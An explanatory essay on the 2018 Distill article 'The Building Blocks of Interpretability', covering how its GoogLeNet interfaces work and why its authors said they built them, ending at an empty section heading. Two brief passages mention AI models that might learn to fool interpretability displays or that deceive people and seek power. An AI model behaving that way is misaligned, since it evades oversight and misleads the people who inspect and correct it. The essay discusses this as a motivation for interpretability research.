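# What "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" (2018) was for: user trust, oversight or learning from neural networks

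## What was the article, and who wrote it?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is an interactive research article about ways to look inside a neural network that classifies images. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such networks, in terms a person can follow. Chris Olah, Arvind Satyanarayan, Ian Johnson, Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert, Katherine Ye and Alexander Mordvintsev published the article on March 6, 2018, in Distill, an online journal for machine learning papers with interactive diagrams. They combined techniques that researchers had mostly developed separately into displays that a reader can explore with a mouse. Their demonstrations use one network, GoogLeNet. In a typical demonstration, GoogLeNet labels a photograph "Labrador retriever", and the display shows how much its detectors for floppy ears contributed to that label.

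### How an image classifier works

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) presented GoogLeNet, their entry to that year's ImageNet competition, where programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million labeled examples. Some categories are hard for people to tell apart, such as "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog". An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the program's five best guesses. Szegedy and colleagues won with an error rate of 6.67% by averaging the predictions of seven networks over 144 croppings of each picture. A single network with a single cropping had an error rate of 10.07%.

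Nobody wrote a rule for telling huskies from Eskimo dogs into GoogLeNet. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic in layers. Its input layer holds the red, green and blue values of a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, and its output layer holds 1,000 probabilities, one for each category. The layers in between, which researchers call hidden layers, turn pixels into probabilities step by step. They consist of neurons, and a neuron is a small formula:

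activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are numbers from the layer before. The weights w and the constant b are the neuron's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero. Its output is called its activation, and researchers interpret a high activation as the neuron "firing" strongly.

Networks that process images apply the same detectors at every position, so the same detector responds to an ear in the top left corner and an ear in the middle. Researchers call each detector a channel, and in GoogLeNet a neuron is one channel at one position. One of the network's later layers has 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels, so it has 103,488 neurons.

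Engineers train a network by showing it millions of examples and gradually adjusting its parameters until it produces the right labels, as Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) explained in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog. They choose the direction of each adjustment using the gradient, a list of slopes that give how fast the network's error would rise or fall if each parameter grew by a tiny amount. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats with new examples. One can also compute slopes for other quantities in the network, such as how fast the score for "Labrador retriever" would rise if a certain neuron fired a little more strongly or a certain pixel became a little brighter. Much of interpretability relies on slopes of this kind.

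During training, the layers develop a rough order that nobody designed. Neurons in the first layers respond to edges and corners. Neurons in the middle layers respond to shapes and components, such as a door or a leaf, and those in the last few layers respond to whole buildings or trees.

### Why nobody could say how it reached its answer

The parameter counts that Szegedy and colleagues list for GoogLeNet's layers add up to about 6.8 million, and classifying one picture takes roughly 1.5 billion operations. Anyone who has the network can print out all of it, but the printout explains nothing to a human reader, even though it is a complete record of how the network reached its answer. In the Google blog post that announced the article under the same title, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) wrote that asking which neurons fired typically gives a result like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which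 even an expert can do little with.

Carter (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, attributed the difficulty to the automated process that determines a network's essential details, which leaves even the engineers who built it without knowledge of them. Neurons also work in combination, which adds to the difficulty. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post from Google's sister laboratory DeepMind two weeks after the article, described these combinations as complex and counterintuitive, and blamed them for the reputation of neural networks as black boxes. Olah (2018), in *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks*, acknowledged to general readers that although a network can recognize images far more accurately than any program people write directly, researchers did not really know how it distinguishes between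 a retriever, a beagle and a German shepherd.

Accuracy alone does not show that a network has learned the right thing. When Mordvintsev and colleagues generated images of what one of Google's own networks associated with the label "dumbbell", every image contained a muscular arm as well as the weight. They guessed that the training pictures had never shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Such a network would do well on test pictures from the same collection, and people would discover its mistake only by testing it on a picture of, say, a dumbbell lying on the floor, or by examining its internals.

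### Where the article came from

The technique that produced the arm starts from random noise and gradually changes the picture until the network responds strongly to it. Google released the code as DeepDream in 2015, and artists used it to make psychedelic pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used the technique for research in *Feature Visualization* (2017), showing what individual neurons in GoogLeNet respond to. They concluded that such pictures would never be enough for a full understanding but were one of the "fundamental building blocks" for it.

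Four months later, that phrase appeared in a title. Olah and Satyanarayan thought the earlier work had lacked a link between the neurons and what the network does in practice. Someone could know that a neuron responds to floppy ears without knowing whether it affected the network's label for a particular photograph.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* ends with an unusually detailed note on who did what. According to the note, the work began in 2015, when Mordvintsev built several interface demonstrations that combined pictures of what neurons detect with their activations and a method for summarizing many numbers with a few. Many of the article's ideas go back to him. Early in 2017 Olah generalized this work and added attribution, an estimate of how much each part of the network contributed to an output. Ye made early prototypes for showing attribution by position in the image, and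 Johnson built a diagram of how groups of neurons feed into one another. Satyanarayan created most of the final interfaces, with a good deal of design help from Carter. Schubert, Olah and Mordvintsev were the main programmers of Lucid, the software library used to make the pictures.

The idea in the title, that existing techniques can be treated as building blocks, came late. Olah, Satyanarayan and Johnson worked it out, and Satyanarayan and Olah then turned it into what they call a grammar, a systematic way to describe an interface by which layers it displays, how it divides them up, what it reports about each piece and in what visual form. The two also wrote most of the text, and their pairing shaped the article. Olah was a research scientist at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. Satyanarayan was a visiting researcher there who worked on data visualization and human-computer interaction,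 the study of how people use computer systems. They addressed both research communities and told each that it had neglected what the other knew.

GoogLeNet was almost four years old when the article came out. The authors chose it because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful to a human eye, but they did not know why. They supplied code for trying the methods on other networks, but the article's examples come from a favorable case.

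*Distill* was a natural place to publish the article because the journal was created for interactive explanations. Carter and Olah (2017), in *Distill*, had announced it a year earlier, with support from OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. They argued that machine learning had plenty of conferences and journals but no venue for such explanations, which a conventional paper cannot carry, so people who made them got no academic credit. The two were also the journal's founding editors, according to Y Combinator's *Distill*, another launch announcement. Publishing there was slightly awkward because two of the article's seven authors ran the journal. Justin Gilmer stepped in as acting editor, and three reviewers, one of them anonymous, read the paper.

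This was a common arrangement at a small journal. In its August update, Distill (2018) counted 12 papers to date, reported that social ties among its contributors often made outside editors necessary, and welcomed Satyanarayan to the editorial team. When the editors suspended the journal in 2021, they acknowledged in Distill (2021) that critics saw it as a vehicle for promoting its own editors. They defended the editors' articles as a public good that had taken an immense amount of work. It is probably fair to say that the article went through real peer review within a small circle of people who shared its authors' enthusiasm. By March 2020 Olah, Carter and Schubert had moved to OpenAI, the affiliation they gave in Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *Zoom In*, a later Distill article on the connections between neurons.

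### Who looks inside, and what for

The word "interpretability" doesn't specify who should do the interpreting. Suppose an animal shelter uses a classifier to record the breeds of the dogs it takes in.

A clerk at the shelter photographs a dog, gets the label "Siberian husky" and has to decide whether to write it down. She is an end user, someone who relies on a system's outputs to do a task but did not build the system. She may know a great deal about dogs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had this kind of person in mind for its explainable AI program. It specified in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that the user would be an expert in the subject but not in machine learning. The clerk has one picture and perhaps a minute to spare, and she cannot change the model. An explanation helps her if it leads her to accept the label when it is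 right and doubt it when it is wrong.

Someone else is responsible for the classifier itself. This person wants to know, before the shelter starts using it, whether it distinguishes the breeds by the dogs or by the snow behind them. Searching a trained model for such faults, ideally before deployment, is auditing. Oversight is broader. It means people's ability to judge and correct what an AI system does, including how it reaches its decisions. It therefore includes both the audit and the repair, such as collecting pictures of huskies on grass and training the model again. An overseer also cares how the model will handle photographs nobody has taken yet, since a model that has been right about every dog so far may still have a fault worth finding. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the terms "auditing" and "human oversight" without defining them, so these definitions are not taken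 from the paper.

The zoologist has never been able to tell the two breeds apart with confidence. If the network does better than she does, it must be picking up some difference between the photographs, and she wants to know what it is. She doesn't have to accept or reject a label, and she isn't responsible for the model. She could delete it afterwards and keep what she had learned. For her, the inspection succeeds if the difference exists in real dogs. If the network relies on the snow in the photographs, she would learn nothing about dogs from it, however well she understood it.

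One person can be in more than one of these positions, and a single display could interest everyone at the shelter. A picture of the detectors that favored "husky" over "Eskimo dog" would give the clerk something to check against the animal, the overseer a lead to follow and the zoologist a hypothesis. But they would judge the picture by different tests, and it could pass one and fail another. For example, a vivid picture full of snow might make the clerk more confident in a wrong label but let the overseer see exactly what to fix. Whether the 2018 interfaces worked therefore depends on which of these people they were for.

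## How do the article's interfaces work?

The interfaces in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* all start from the activations of GoogLeNet's hidden layers as it processes one photograph. Several demonstrations use a photograph of a puppy next to a kitten, so "Labrador retriever" and "tiger cat" are both reasonable labels.

### A hidden layer as a cube

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" treats each hidden layer of GoogLeNet as a three-dimensional cube of activations, because the network runs every channel at every position. Two axes give the horizontal and vertical position in the picture, and the third gives the channel.

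The layers have names such as mixed3a and mixed5b, where the number and letter show how deep the layer is. There are nine of them, according to Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), whose *SUMMIT* is a later system for exploring the same network. The article's opening figure uses the sixth, mixed4d, which has 14 by 14 positions and 528 channels. At this depth, each of the 196 positions corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels in the photograph, although the neurons there also receive information from the surrounding area.

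There are three obvious ways to cut the cube. A single cell is a neuron. A column through all the channels at one position is a list of 528 numbers that records how strongly each detector fired in that part of the picture. A flat sheet holds one channel's activations at all 196 positions, and one can lay it over the photograph as a heat map of where that detector fired. Much of the article is about what a reader gains and loses with each cut.

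### Pictures in place of numbers

A person can't interpret a column of 528 numbers without knowing what the channels detect. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" shows what they detect using feature visualization, the technique behind DeepDream.

To visualize a feature, the program starts with an image of random noise and adjusts its pixels, while keeping fixed the parameters that training would adjust. At each step, it computes how much the chosen activation would rise or fall if each pixel became slightly brighter, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the activation. The researcher can choose to maximize one neuron at one position, a channel summed over all positions, or the network's score for a label. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert mostly used whole channels.

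Optimizing an image to excite a channel helps separate what causes the activation from what usually accompanies it, because optimization adds only what raises the activation. Searching a collection of photographs for the ones that excite the channel most would be simpler, but nearly every photograph of a floppy ear also contains a dog's head, so the photographs alone don't show whether the channel responds to the ear or the head.

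Without constraints, however, the procedure produces pictures full of fine-grained noise that excite the neuron but resemble nothing in a real photograph. Researchers therefore add constraints. Some penalize fine-grained variation or blur the picture at every step. Others shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still excite the neuron after these changes can build up. The strongest constraint is a second model that has learned what natural images look like. It gives the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the second model. Even a well-made picture may show only one of several things that excite a neuron. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) examines how reliable such pictures are in general.

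*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pairs each activation with a picture of what that neuron detects and sorts the pairs by the size of the activation. The result is called a semantic dictionary. A reader who points at the puppy's ear sees a short row of pictures, with the most active detector first. The pictures let the reader see that "the floppy ear detector fired", as Olah and Satyanarayan put it, and not just that neuron 538 did.

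"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses images instead of labels such as "floppy ear" because a word loses information. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. A network may also detect something that people recognize but have no name for. The article's example is the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network may even have learned distinctions that no person has drawn, which words could not describe at all. In a network that processes sound, the entries would presumably be audio clips.

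The reader still has to interpret the pictures. People chose the name "floppy ear detector" for a channel after looking at its picture, and someone else could have chosen a different name.

The same technique can also produce a single picture for a whole column of the cube. The program optimizes the picture for all 528 channels together, weighting each by how strongly it fired at that position. Repeating this for every position in mixed4d gives 196 small pictures, which are tiled in their original places to show roughly what the layer detected in each part of the photograph. The authors make these grids for several layers. Tiles from layers near the input show combinations of edges, while those from later layers show ears, snouts, heads and legs. The authors also scale the area of each tile by the overall size of the activations there, to show where the layer responded strongly.

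The grids look tidier than the method alone would make them. *Activation Grids*, the article's code notebook, includes a simple version that optimizes each tile independently, and warns that some dog snouts may then face left and others right. The better version sorts the positions into six overlapping groups with similar activations and lets the tiles in a group share part of their image. Each tile can still, in principle, become any picture, but similar tiles are more likely to look alike. This makes the grid easier to read, but it also means that some of the smoothness from tile to tile comes from a presentation choice.

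### Which detectors affected the label

A detector can fire strongly without affecting the answer. To connect the two, the authors use attribution, and they choose about the simplest method available:

attribution = activation × gradient

The gradient here is the rate at which a label's score changes as that neuron's activation changes. The score is the raw total the network computes for each label before converting the totals into probabilities. One can think of it as the evidence for that label alone, whereas a label's probability also rises when the evidence for the other labels falls.

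The product estimates how much of the score would disappear if the neuron's activation were zero. The estimate would be exact if the slope stayed the same as the activation fell to zero. In a deep network it usually doesn't, because later neurons switch on and off as their inputs change, so *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* calls the method a linear approximation. The method needs far less computation than silencing the 103,488 neurons of mixed4d one at a time, which would mean running the network 103,488 times, while a single backward pass gives all the slopes. *Attribution Patching* later applied the same shortcut to language models, multiplying the slope by the difference between a neuron's activations on two inputs. The 2018 formula is the case where the second activation is zero.

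"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" said that no attribution method was clearly right, that there was reason to think all the existing ones were slightly wrong, and that its interfaces would work with almost any substitute for this formula. GoogLeNet contains steps called max pooling, which pass on only the largest value in each small neighborhood. In such a step, the whole slope goes to the largest value and none to its neighbors, which covers a map of attributions with noise and checkerboard patterns. The article's maps by position instead share the slope among the neighbors in proportion to their activations and cancel out the checkerboards, so they show a smoothed version of the network's slopes.

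Attribution methods already existed in 2018, and their results were usually shown as a saliency map, a heat map over the photograph that highlights the pixels with the most influence on the label. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" criticizes this interface for two reasons. First, a pixel's meaning depends almost entirely on its neighbors, its value changes if someone brightens the photograph, and it is very far from an idea such as "Labrador retriever", so readers learn very little from seeing that a certain brown pixel mattered. Second, a saliency map covers only one label at a time, and a reader who wonders why a patch is bright can't click on it to find out. An existing method, class activation mapping, did draw on hidden layers, but it projected the result back onto the photograph, so the reader still saw which areas mattered but not what the network had detected in them.

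The article applies attribution to the hidden layers, so a reader can ask whether the floppy ear that the network detected at a given position mattered, rather than whether a pixel's color did. The reader can then add up the results by position or by channel.

### An invented example

Suppose a layer has two positions, one over a dog's ear and one over its muzzle, and three channels, which detect ears, snouts and fur. The numbers in this example are invented. At the ear position, the ear, snout and fur activations are 4, 0 and 2, and the slopes of the "Labrador retriever" score with respect to these activations are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.25. At the muzzle position, the activations are 0, 3 and 1, and the slopes are 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The fur slopes are negative, so more fur would lower the score, perhaps because long fur suggests a different breed.

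| | Ear channel | Snout channel | Fur channel | Sum by position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear position | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5 | **1.5** |
| Muzzle position | 0 × 0.5 = 0 | 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 | 1 × (−0.1) = −0.1 | **0.5** |
| Sum by channel | **2.0** | **0.6** | **−0.6** | **2.0** |

Adding along the rows gives attribution by position. The ear region contributed 1.5 and the muzzle region 0.5, so a map would show the ear region as three times as important. The map would not show that anything counted against the label, since the ear region would look the same if the ear channel had contributed 1.5 and the fur channel nothing.

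Adding down the columns gives attribution by channel, which shows the fur channel's total of −0.6. The total doesn't include location, so it doesn't show that five sixths of the fur channel's effect came from the ear region. Cancellation can hide a channel's effect entirely. A channel that added 1 to the score in one place and subtracted 1 in another would have a total of zero and would drop out of any list of the most important channels.

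Both summaries add up to 2.0, because they are the same six numbers added in different directions. The full table keeps both the places and the channels, but for mixed4d it would have 196 rows and 528 columns, and there would be a separate table for each of the 1,000 labels.

Another limit of the table is that a detector that did not fire gets no attribution, however the entries are added up. At the muzzle position, for example, the ear channel has a slope of 0.5 but an activation of 0, so its attribution is 0. To find out what would have changed the score, such as an ear where there was none, readers have to look at the slopes themselves.

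### What the reader can do with positions and channels

The article's interface for positions computes the attribution from each position to all 1,000 labels. Since nobody can read a thousand numbers per position, it uses dimensionality reduction to compress them into a few values, which it displays as a map over the grid of small pictures. Pointing at a position brings up the labels it supports most. This gives the reader a rough idea of which regions support which labels and helps them decide where to look more closely. A single position still mixes many detectors together, as in the rows of the table.

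Pointing at a position also brings up maps over the other hidden layers. The formula doesn't require the output to be a label, so one can replace the label's score with the activation of a later neuron and estimate how much each earlier neuron contributed to it. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" presents this as a case where designing an interface led its authors to generalize a technique. Attribution normally ran between the input and the output, but once the hidden layers had pictures, it made sense to run it between those layers too because people could understand the result.

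The interface for channels follows the same pattern, starting with pictures of the channels that contributed most to the label. Pointing at a channel shows a heat map of where it fired and a list of the labels it supports most. Clicking on it shows the channels in lower layers that contributed most to it and the channels in higher layers that it supports most. A user could start with the label, find a detector for floppy ears, and trace which simpler detectors fed into it.

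"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" acknowledges two problems with this approach. Adding up the numbers discards too much information, as the invented example shows, and not adding them up leaves far too many to read. Even the 528 channels can be overwhelming, since a clerk with a minute to spare could look at four or five. The paper estimates that it would take hours of human auditing to understand the long tail of channels that each affect the output slightly.

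### Grouping neurons that fire together

The cuts by position and by channel follow the shape of the cube, but the most useful pieces need not. Many neurons fire together, such as those that respond to some aspect of the same ear, and many others hardly fire at all. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" therefore uses matrix factorization, a standard mathematical technique, to find groups of neurons that combine positions and channels.

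They first flatten the cube into a table A with one row per position and one column per channel. They then look for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ WH, with no negative entries in W or H

Each row of H describes one group as a mix of channels. The matching column of W records how strongly that mix occurs at each position. The program sets the entries to minimize the squared differences between A and WH. With six groups in mixed4d, W has 196 × 6 entries and H has 6 × 528, so 4,344 numbers approximate the 103,488 in A.

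Adding a third position to the invented example shows the idea. Say the dog's other ear is half turned away, and the three channels fire there at 2, 0 and 1, exactly half as strongly as at the first ear. Two groups now describe all three positions:

- Group 1 is the mix (2, 0, 1), ear with some fur. It occurs at the first ear with strength 2 and at the second with strength 1.
- Group 2 is the mix (0, 3, 1), snout with a little fur. It occurs at the muzzle with strength 1.

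In this example, multiplying the strengths by the mixes gives back every activation exactly, but in a real layer the match is only approximate. The reader can now look at two groups, a furry ear and a furry muzzle, and see what the network detected and where for each. The fur channel belongs to both groups, which would be impossible if the program had put each channel in only one group.

An interface can treat such a group like a single neuron. It shows a picture of the group's mix of channels, a heat map from its column of W, and an attribution, which is calculated by multiplying each of the group's activations by the corresponding slope and adding the results. At the first ear the total is again 1.5, so the fur channel's negative contribution is still hidden. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" accepts that any grouping loses some information, and argues only that a well-chosen one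 loses less for the same number of pieces.

The ban on negative entries makes the groups less efficient at reproducing the activations. Without it, the program could describe a region as a lot of ear minus some snout, with one group canceling part of another. The authors accepted the loss of efficiency because the groups seemed more independent and more meaningful with the ban in place, though this was an impression they didn't measure.

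What the program should try to reproduce depends on what the reader wants to know. The authors name three options:

- To show what the network detected, factorize the activations.
- To show what would change its behavior, factorize the gradients.
- To show what caused its present answer, factorize the attributions.

Groups can also be chosen to balance activations and attributions. A person investigating why GoogLeNet mislabeled a dog would probably want the attributions, because some of what the network detected didn't contribute to the mistake. The article's diagram of groups in a single layer uses the activations, which are the easiest case because neurons in GoogLeNet never output negative numbers. Gradients and attributions can be negative, as they are for the fur channel, so a method that doesn't allow negative entries can't reproduce them directly. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability"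 mentions that clever changes to the table, or custom software, make more general goals possible.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" also tries to connect groups across several layers. A group in an early layer is most useful if it feeds mainly into one group in the next layer, because a diagram can then show a few thick lines instead of many tangled ones. To encourage this, the researchers split each activation in the early layer among the later groups, in proportion to the size of its attribution to each. With six later groups, the table's 528 columns become 3,168. They factorize this wider table and then merge the shares again. They weren't confident in this method, which tends to create separate groups whenever the same channel has different effects in different places, and they expected that someone might replace it.

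Another drawback of groups is that the program computes them separately for each photograph, so a reader who has learned what the six groups mean for one dog has to start again with another. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" acknowledges this limitation and points to early work on combinations of neurons that keep their meaning from one picture to the next. Hohman and colleagues similarly argue in *SUMMIT* that people tire of single-image explanations after inspecting a handful, and have to compare many by hand to learn what the network relies on for a whole category. Their own system counts the most active channels over all the photographs in a category.

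### A grammar for building interfaces

Satyanarayan and Olah devised a grammar that describes all these displays in the same terms. In it, an interface is a collection of elements, each defined by a few choices. Their example is the opening figure, which compares "Labrador retriever" with "tiger cat".

| Choice | What it settles | In the opening figure |
|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Which layers to display | The layer mixed4d |
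| Atoms | How to divide a layer into pieces | Channels |
| Content | What to report about each piece | Attribution to the two labels, and activations |
| Presentation | What visual form to use | A picture for each channel, and a heat map |
| Operations | How to filter the content or carry it to another layer | Keep the channels that matter for the two labels |

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" makes the figure in three steps. It first gives each channel of mixed4d its picture. It then computes the channels' attribution to the two labels and shows only the channels that matter for the choice, each with a net evidence score, in effect its attribution to one label minus its attribution to the other. Finally, pointing at a channel brings up a heat map of where it fired. Someone who suspects that the puppy's ears led the network to favor "Labrador retriever" can look for an ear detector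 among the channels that support that label, and then check that it fired on the puppy and not on the kitten.

The third step restores only some of the information lost in adding up by channel, because the heat map shows activations, which can give a different impression from attributions. In the invented example, the fur channel fires twice as strongly at the first ear as at the muzzle, but it counts against the label five times as much there.

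The grammar makes it easy to see what other interfaces could be built. Replacing channels with positions gives a map of which regions favor the dog and which favor the cat. Replacing them with groups gives a shorter list. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had published a method for estimating which training examples most influenced a model's output, and "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" proposed treating training examples as another substrate. An interface could then show which training photographs did most to make the floppy-ear detectors fire, or to make those detectors count toward "Labrador retriever". Other interfaces could compare two models, or one model at different stages of training. If the network's parameters were also a substrate, people could use an interface to change a model as well as inspect it.

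These interfaces were all proposals. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" presented its grammar as a way to explore possible interfaces systematically and to evaluate whether an interface meets its goals. The grammar works well for exploration but is less helpful for evaluation. It can show that one display uses channels and another uses groups, but researchers can learn whether groups would help an overseer find a fault sooner only by watching overseers use both.

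### The evidence in the article

The article demonstrates its interfaces on photographs that the authors selected. It includes no user study comparing how people do a task with and without the interfaces, and no benchmark scoring them against other methods. The code is provided in notebooks that run in a web browser without any setup, so readers can reproduce the diagrams or load their own photographs. Near the start, the authors call their interfaces "speculative".

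This was normal at the time. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018), a survey from the same year, found that most work from the AI research communities included no user studies. Papers on interactive systems often gave example uses, but only some also tested the systems with users. The survey still used the article's interface as an example of where research should go next, and suggested that combining such techniques could lead to major breakthroughs.

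With the notebooks, anyone can check that GoogLeNet produces the displays in the article and look for photographs on which they make less sense. Most papers of the period offered static figures, which allowed much less checking. But a reader who sees a floppy ear light up on a puppy already knows that the picture contains a puppy, and she can easily feel that she understands the network better. The demonstrations can't establish whether she does, for instance whether she could now predict how GoogLeNet will label the next photograph.

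## What reasons did its authors give for the work?

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives three reasons in its first sentence for explaining the decisions of neural networks: to build confidence about how a network will behave in the real world, to detect bias in it, and to satisfy scientific curiosity. The last sentence adds that interpretability could enable "meaningful human oversight" and help people build "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems". An aligned system is one that does what people want from it. Nearly everything in between is about how to make a good interface.

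### The opening and closing sentences

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" doesn't rank the three reasons, and it introduces them with "including", which suggests there are others. It also says little about what each one means.

Olah explained the first reason more fully in a 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, titled *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that developers can test a system only on the cases in their data and the ones they think of, which leaves a great deal of uncertainty about all other cases. He worried about systems that do the right thing for the wrong reasons. The network that associated dumbbells with muscular arms is a mild example.

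"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" returns to bias only briefly, to mention that discrimination may run so subtly through a model's behavior that a person judging the model's outputs would find it hard to criticize. None of the paper's demonstrations shows GoogLeNet making a biased decision. They mostly show how it recognizes a dog, which suits the third reason, curiosity, better than the other two.

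The closing sentence partly overlaps with the opening one. Fairness corresponds to the opening's detection of bias, and safety is close to its confidence about real-world behavior. The closing sentence adds oversight and alignment and leaves out curiosity. Its promise holds only "if we succeed" in building powerful and trustworthy interfaces, and the authors say they have a lot of work left to do. The promise is therefore about what interpretability might become, rather than what the 2018 interfaces could already do.

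Most of the text is about a more modest reason for the work. The authors thought researchers had studied good techniques in isolation and presented them through "impoverished interfaces", such as the saliency map, and so wasted much of their value. They wanted to find out what combining the techniques made possible. They discuss goals an interface might have, such as showing what the network recognizes, showing how its understanding develops from layer to layer, and keeping the amount of information manageable.

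These are goals for a display, and they don't include a task someone would use it for, such as finding a fault before deployment or deciding whether to believe a label. The opening figure comes closest, because the paper presents it as a way to evaluate hypotheses about why the network favored one label over another. An overseer investigating a mistake would want to do that, but so would someone who was only curious about how the network tells dogs from cats.

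### "Users", "auditing" and "trust"

Three words in the article could easily mislead a reader who comes to it from explainable AI or from AI safety.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" mentions "users" a handful of times. The authors worry that hundreds of channels would overwhelm users, hope that better groups of neurons will make it less tedious for users to understand a network, and want displays that don't lead users to wrong conclusions about the model. In every case the user is whoever operates the interface. That could be the clerk at the animal shelter, but the authors never describe anyone in her position, who has to make a decision about a label.

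The article uses "auditing" once, for the work of reading through all the minor channels, when the authors estimate how long that would take. They don't describe a procedure for checking a model before release or say who would carry one out. "Oversight" also occurs once, in the last sentence. Both ideas are compatible with the article, but a reader who finds a program for auditing AI systems in it is probably reading some of that program into the text.

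"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" discusses trust at more length, but the aim is an interface that people can trust. A section near the end considers whether neurons keep the same meaning from one image to another and whether attribution methods can be believed. It gives two reasons why this matters. The stakes can be high, "as in safety and fairness", and a model trained to look good in an interface might learn to fool it. The paper never discusses how to make people trust the model. A trustworthy interface could well reduce trust in the model by showing an overseer a fault she hadn't suspected.

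"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" comes closest to mentioning trust in a model with the phrase about "building confidence" in the first sentence. The phrase refers to confidence about how networks will behave. It could be read as a wish to reassure people, but it sounds more like being able to predict a network, since a person can be quite confident that a network will fail.

The reference list also supports this reading. Its 39 entries include neither DARPA's explainable AI program nor LIME, a well-known 2016 method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier. LIME's inventors presented it as a way to help people decide whether to trust that prediction. Much of the human-computer interaction research the paper cites is about tools for people who build or analyze models, such as ActiVis, for exploring large neural networks used in industry, and ModelTracker, for analyzing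 a model's performance.

This isn't strong evidence by itself. LIME treats the model as a black box, so authors writing about hidden layers had a technical reason to leave it out, and DARPA's program had started only the year before. Still, if the authors had wanted to present this work as a contribution to user trust, they would have had an obvious literature to cite, and they didn't cite it.

### The conversations about safety

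The most direct evidence that the authors were thinking about safety is in the acknowledgments, where they thank Tom Brown, Catherine Olsson, Daniel Dewey, Ajeya Cotra, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano for conversations "on the relationship of interpretability to safety". Amodei and Christiano were safety researchers at the AI company OpenAI. Dewey and Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded this kind of research.

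Amodei, Brown and Christiano had also co-written a 2017 paper on training models from human feedback. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* cites that paper when it proposes that people could give feedback on how a model reaches its decisions as well as on the decisions themselves. The conversations probably influenced this passage, though the authors don't say so.

The acknowledgment shows that at least one of the seven authors was discussing safety with people who worked on it full time. It doesn't show which authors took part, when they did, or whether the discussions determined what the team built. Mordvintsev had built the first demonstrations in 2015, and the conversations could have happened at any time up to publication. The authors separately thank eight people for detailed feedback that strengthened the article, and none of the six is in that group.

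There is other evidence of Olah's reasons. In 2016, he published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei and others, a paper on how to prevent accidents with AI systems. In a second interview from 2021, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah recalled a dinner with Amodei in 2012 or 2013, when they were already friends and Olah was still working on 3D printers.

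### What Google told the public

Google's two blog posts about the article contain no hint of these conversations. In the first, published the same day as the article, Olah and Satyanarayan presented the work as part of an attempt to answer one of the most exciting questions in deep learning, how neural networks do what they do. They ended by looking forward to a "deeper human understanding of neural networks". In the second, written for general readers and published six days later, Olah said the research gave a better understanding of why networks make the decisions they do.

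Neither post mentions safety, oversight, auditing or bias. Of the three reasons in the article's first sentence, only curiosity appears in the posts. This may reflect the habits of corporate blogs more than the authors' views, since a company announcing research has little incentive to dwell on what its own technology might do wrong. But Olah and Satyanarayan wrote both the article and the first post, and they evidently thought the work was worth announcing without mentioning its safety uses.

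Both 2018 posts compare the techniques to an "MRI for neural networks". A neuroscientist can use MRI scans to study how brains work in general, and a doctor can use them to look for a tumor in one patient. The posts are about the first kind of use.

The medical sense of the metaphor came later. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" that would be likely to detect whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan the model, treat the problem with further training and scan again, as a doctor does with a patient. By then he and Olah had helped found Anthropic, another AI company, and he wrote that the field had been trying for several years to create an accurate MRI for AI. The launch posts had used the metaphor for a different purpose, and it would be a mistake to read the medical meaning back into them.

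*Making sense of neural networks’ febrile dreams*, a short MIT Technology Review item on the launch, added a practical reason of its own. It suggested that such visualizations could help reveal why a self-driving car had made a serious error. It also said that people tend to want to know why a decision was made even when it was correct. This second point is closer to an end user's interests than anything in "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" or Google's posts.

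A year later Olah and Schubert, by then at OpenAI, gave a very different public explanation. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* (2019) announced a follow-up technique that maps what a layer's neurons jointly represent across hundreds of thousands of examples. In it, they wrote that understanding networks "isn't solely a question of scientific curiosity". They argued that people who lack this understanding are handicapped in auditing a network and, where the stakes are high, in making sure it is safe. They contrasted this with ordinary critical software, where engineers can review every path through the code before releasing it.

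It is hard to know whether their reasons had changed or they had moved to a place where it was more natural to state them. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he left Google because he had developed a strong and idiosyncratic vision of how to do interpretability research, wanted a group to pursue it, and wanted to share the work publicly while it was in progress. He and his managers agreed that Google probably wasn't the best place for that, and he didn't give safety as his reason for leaving.

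### Four benefits, ranked in 2019

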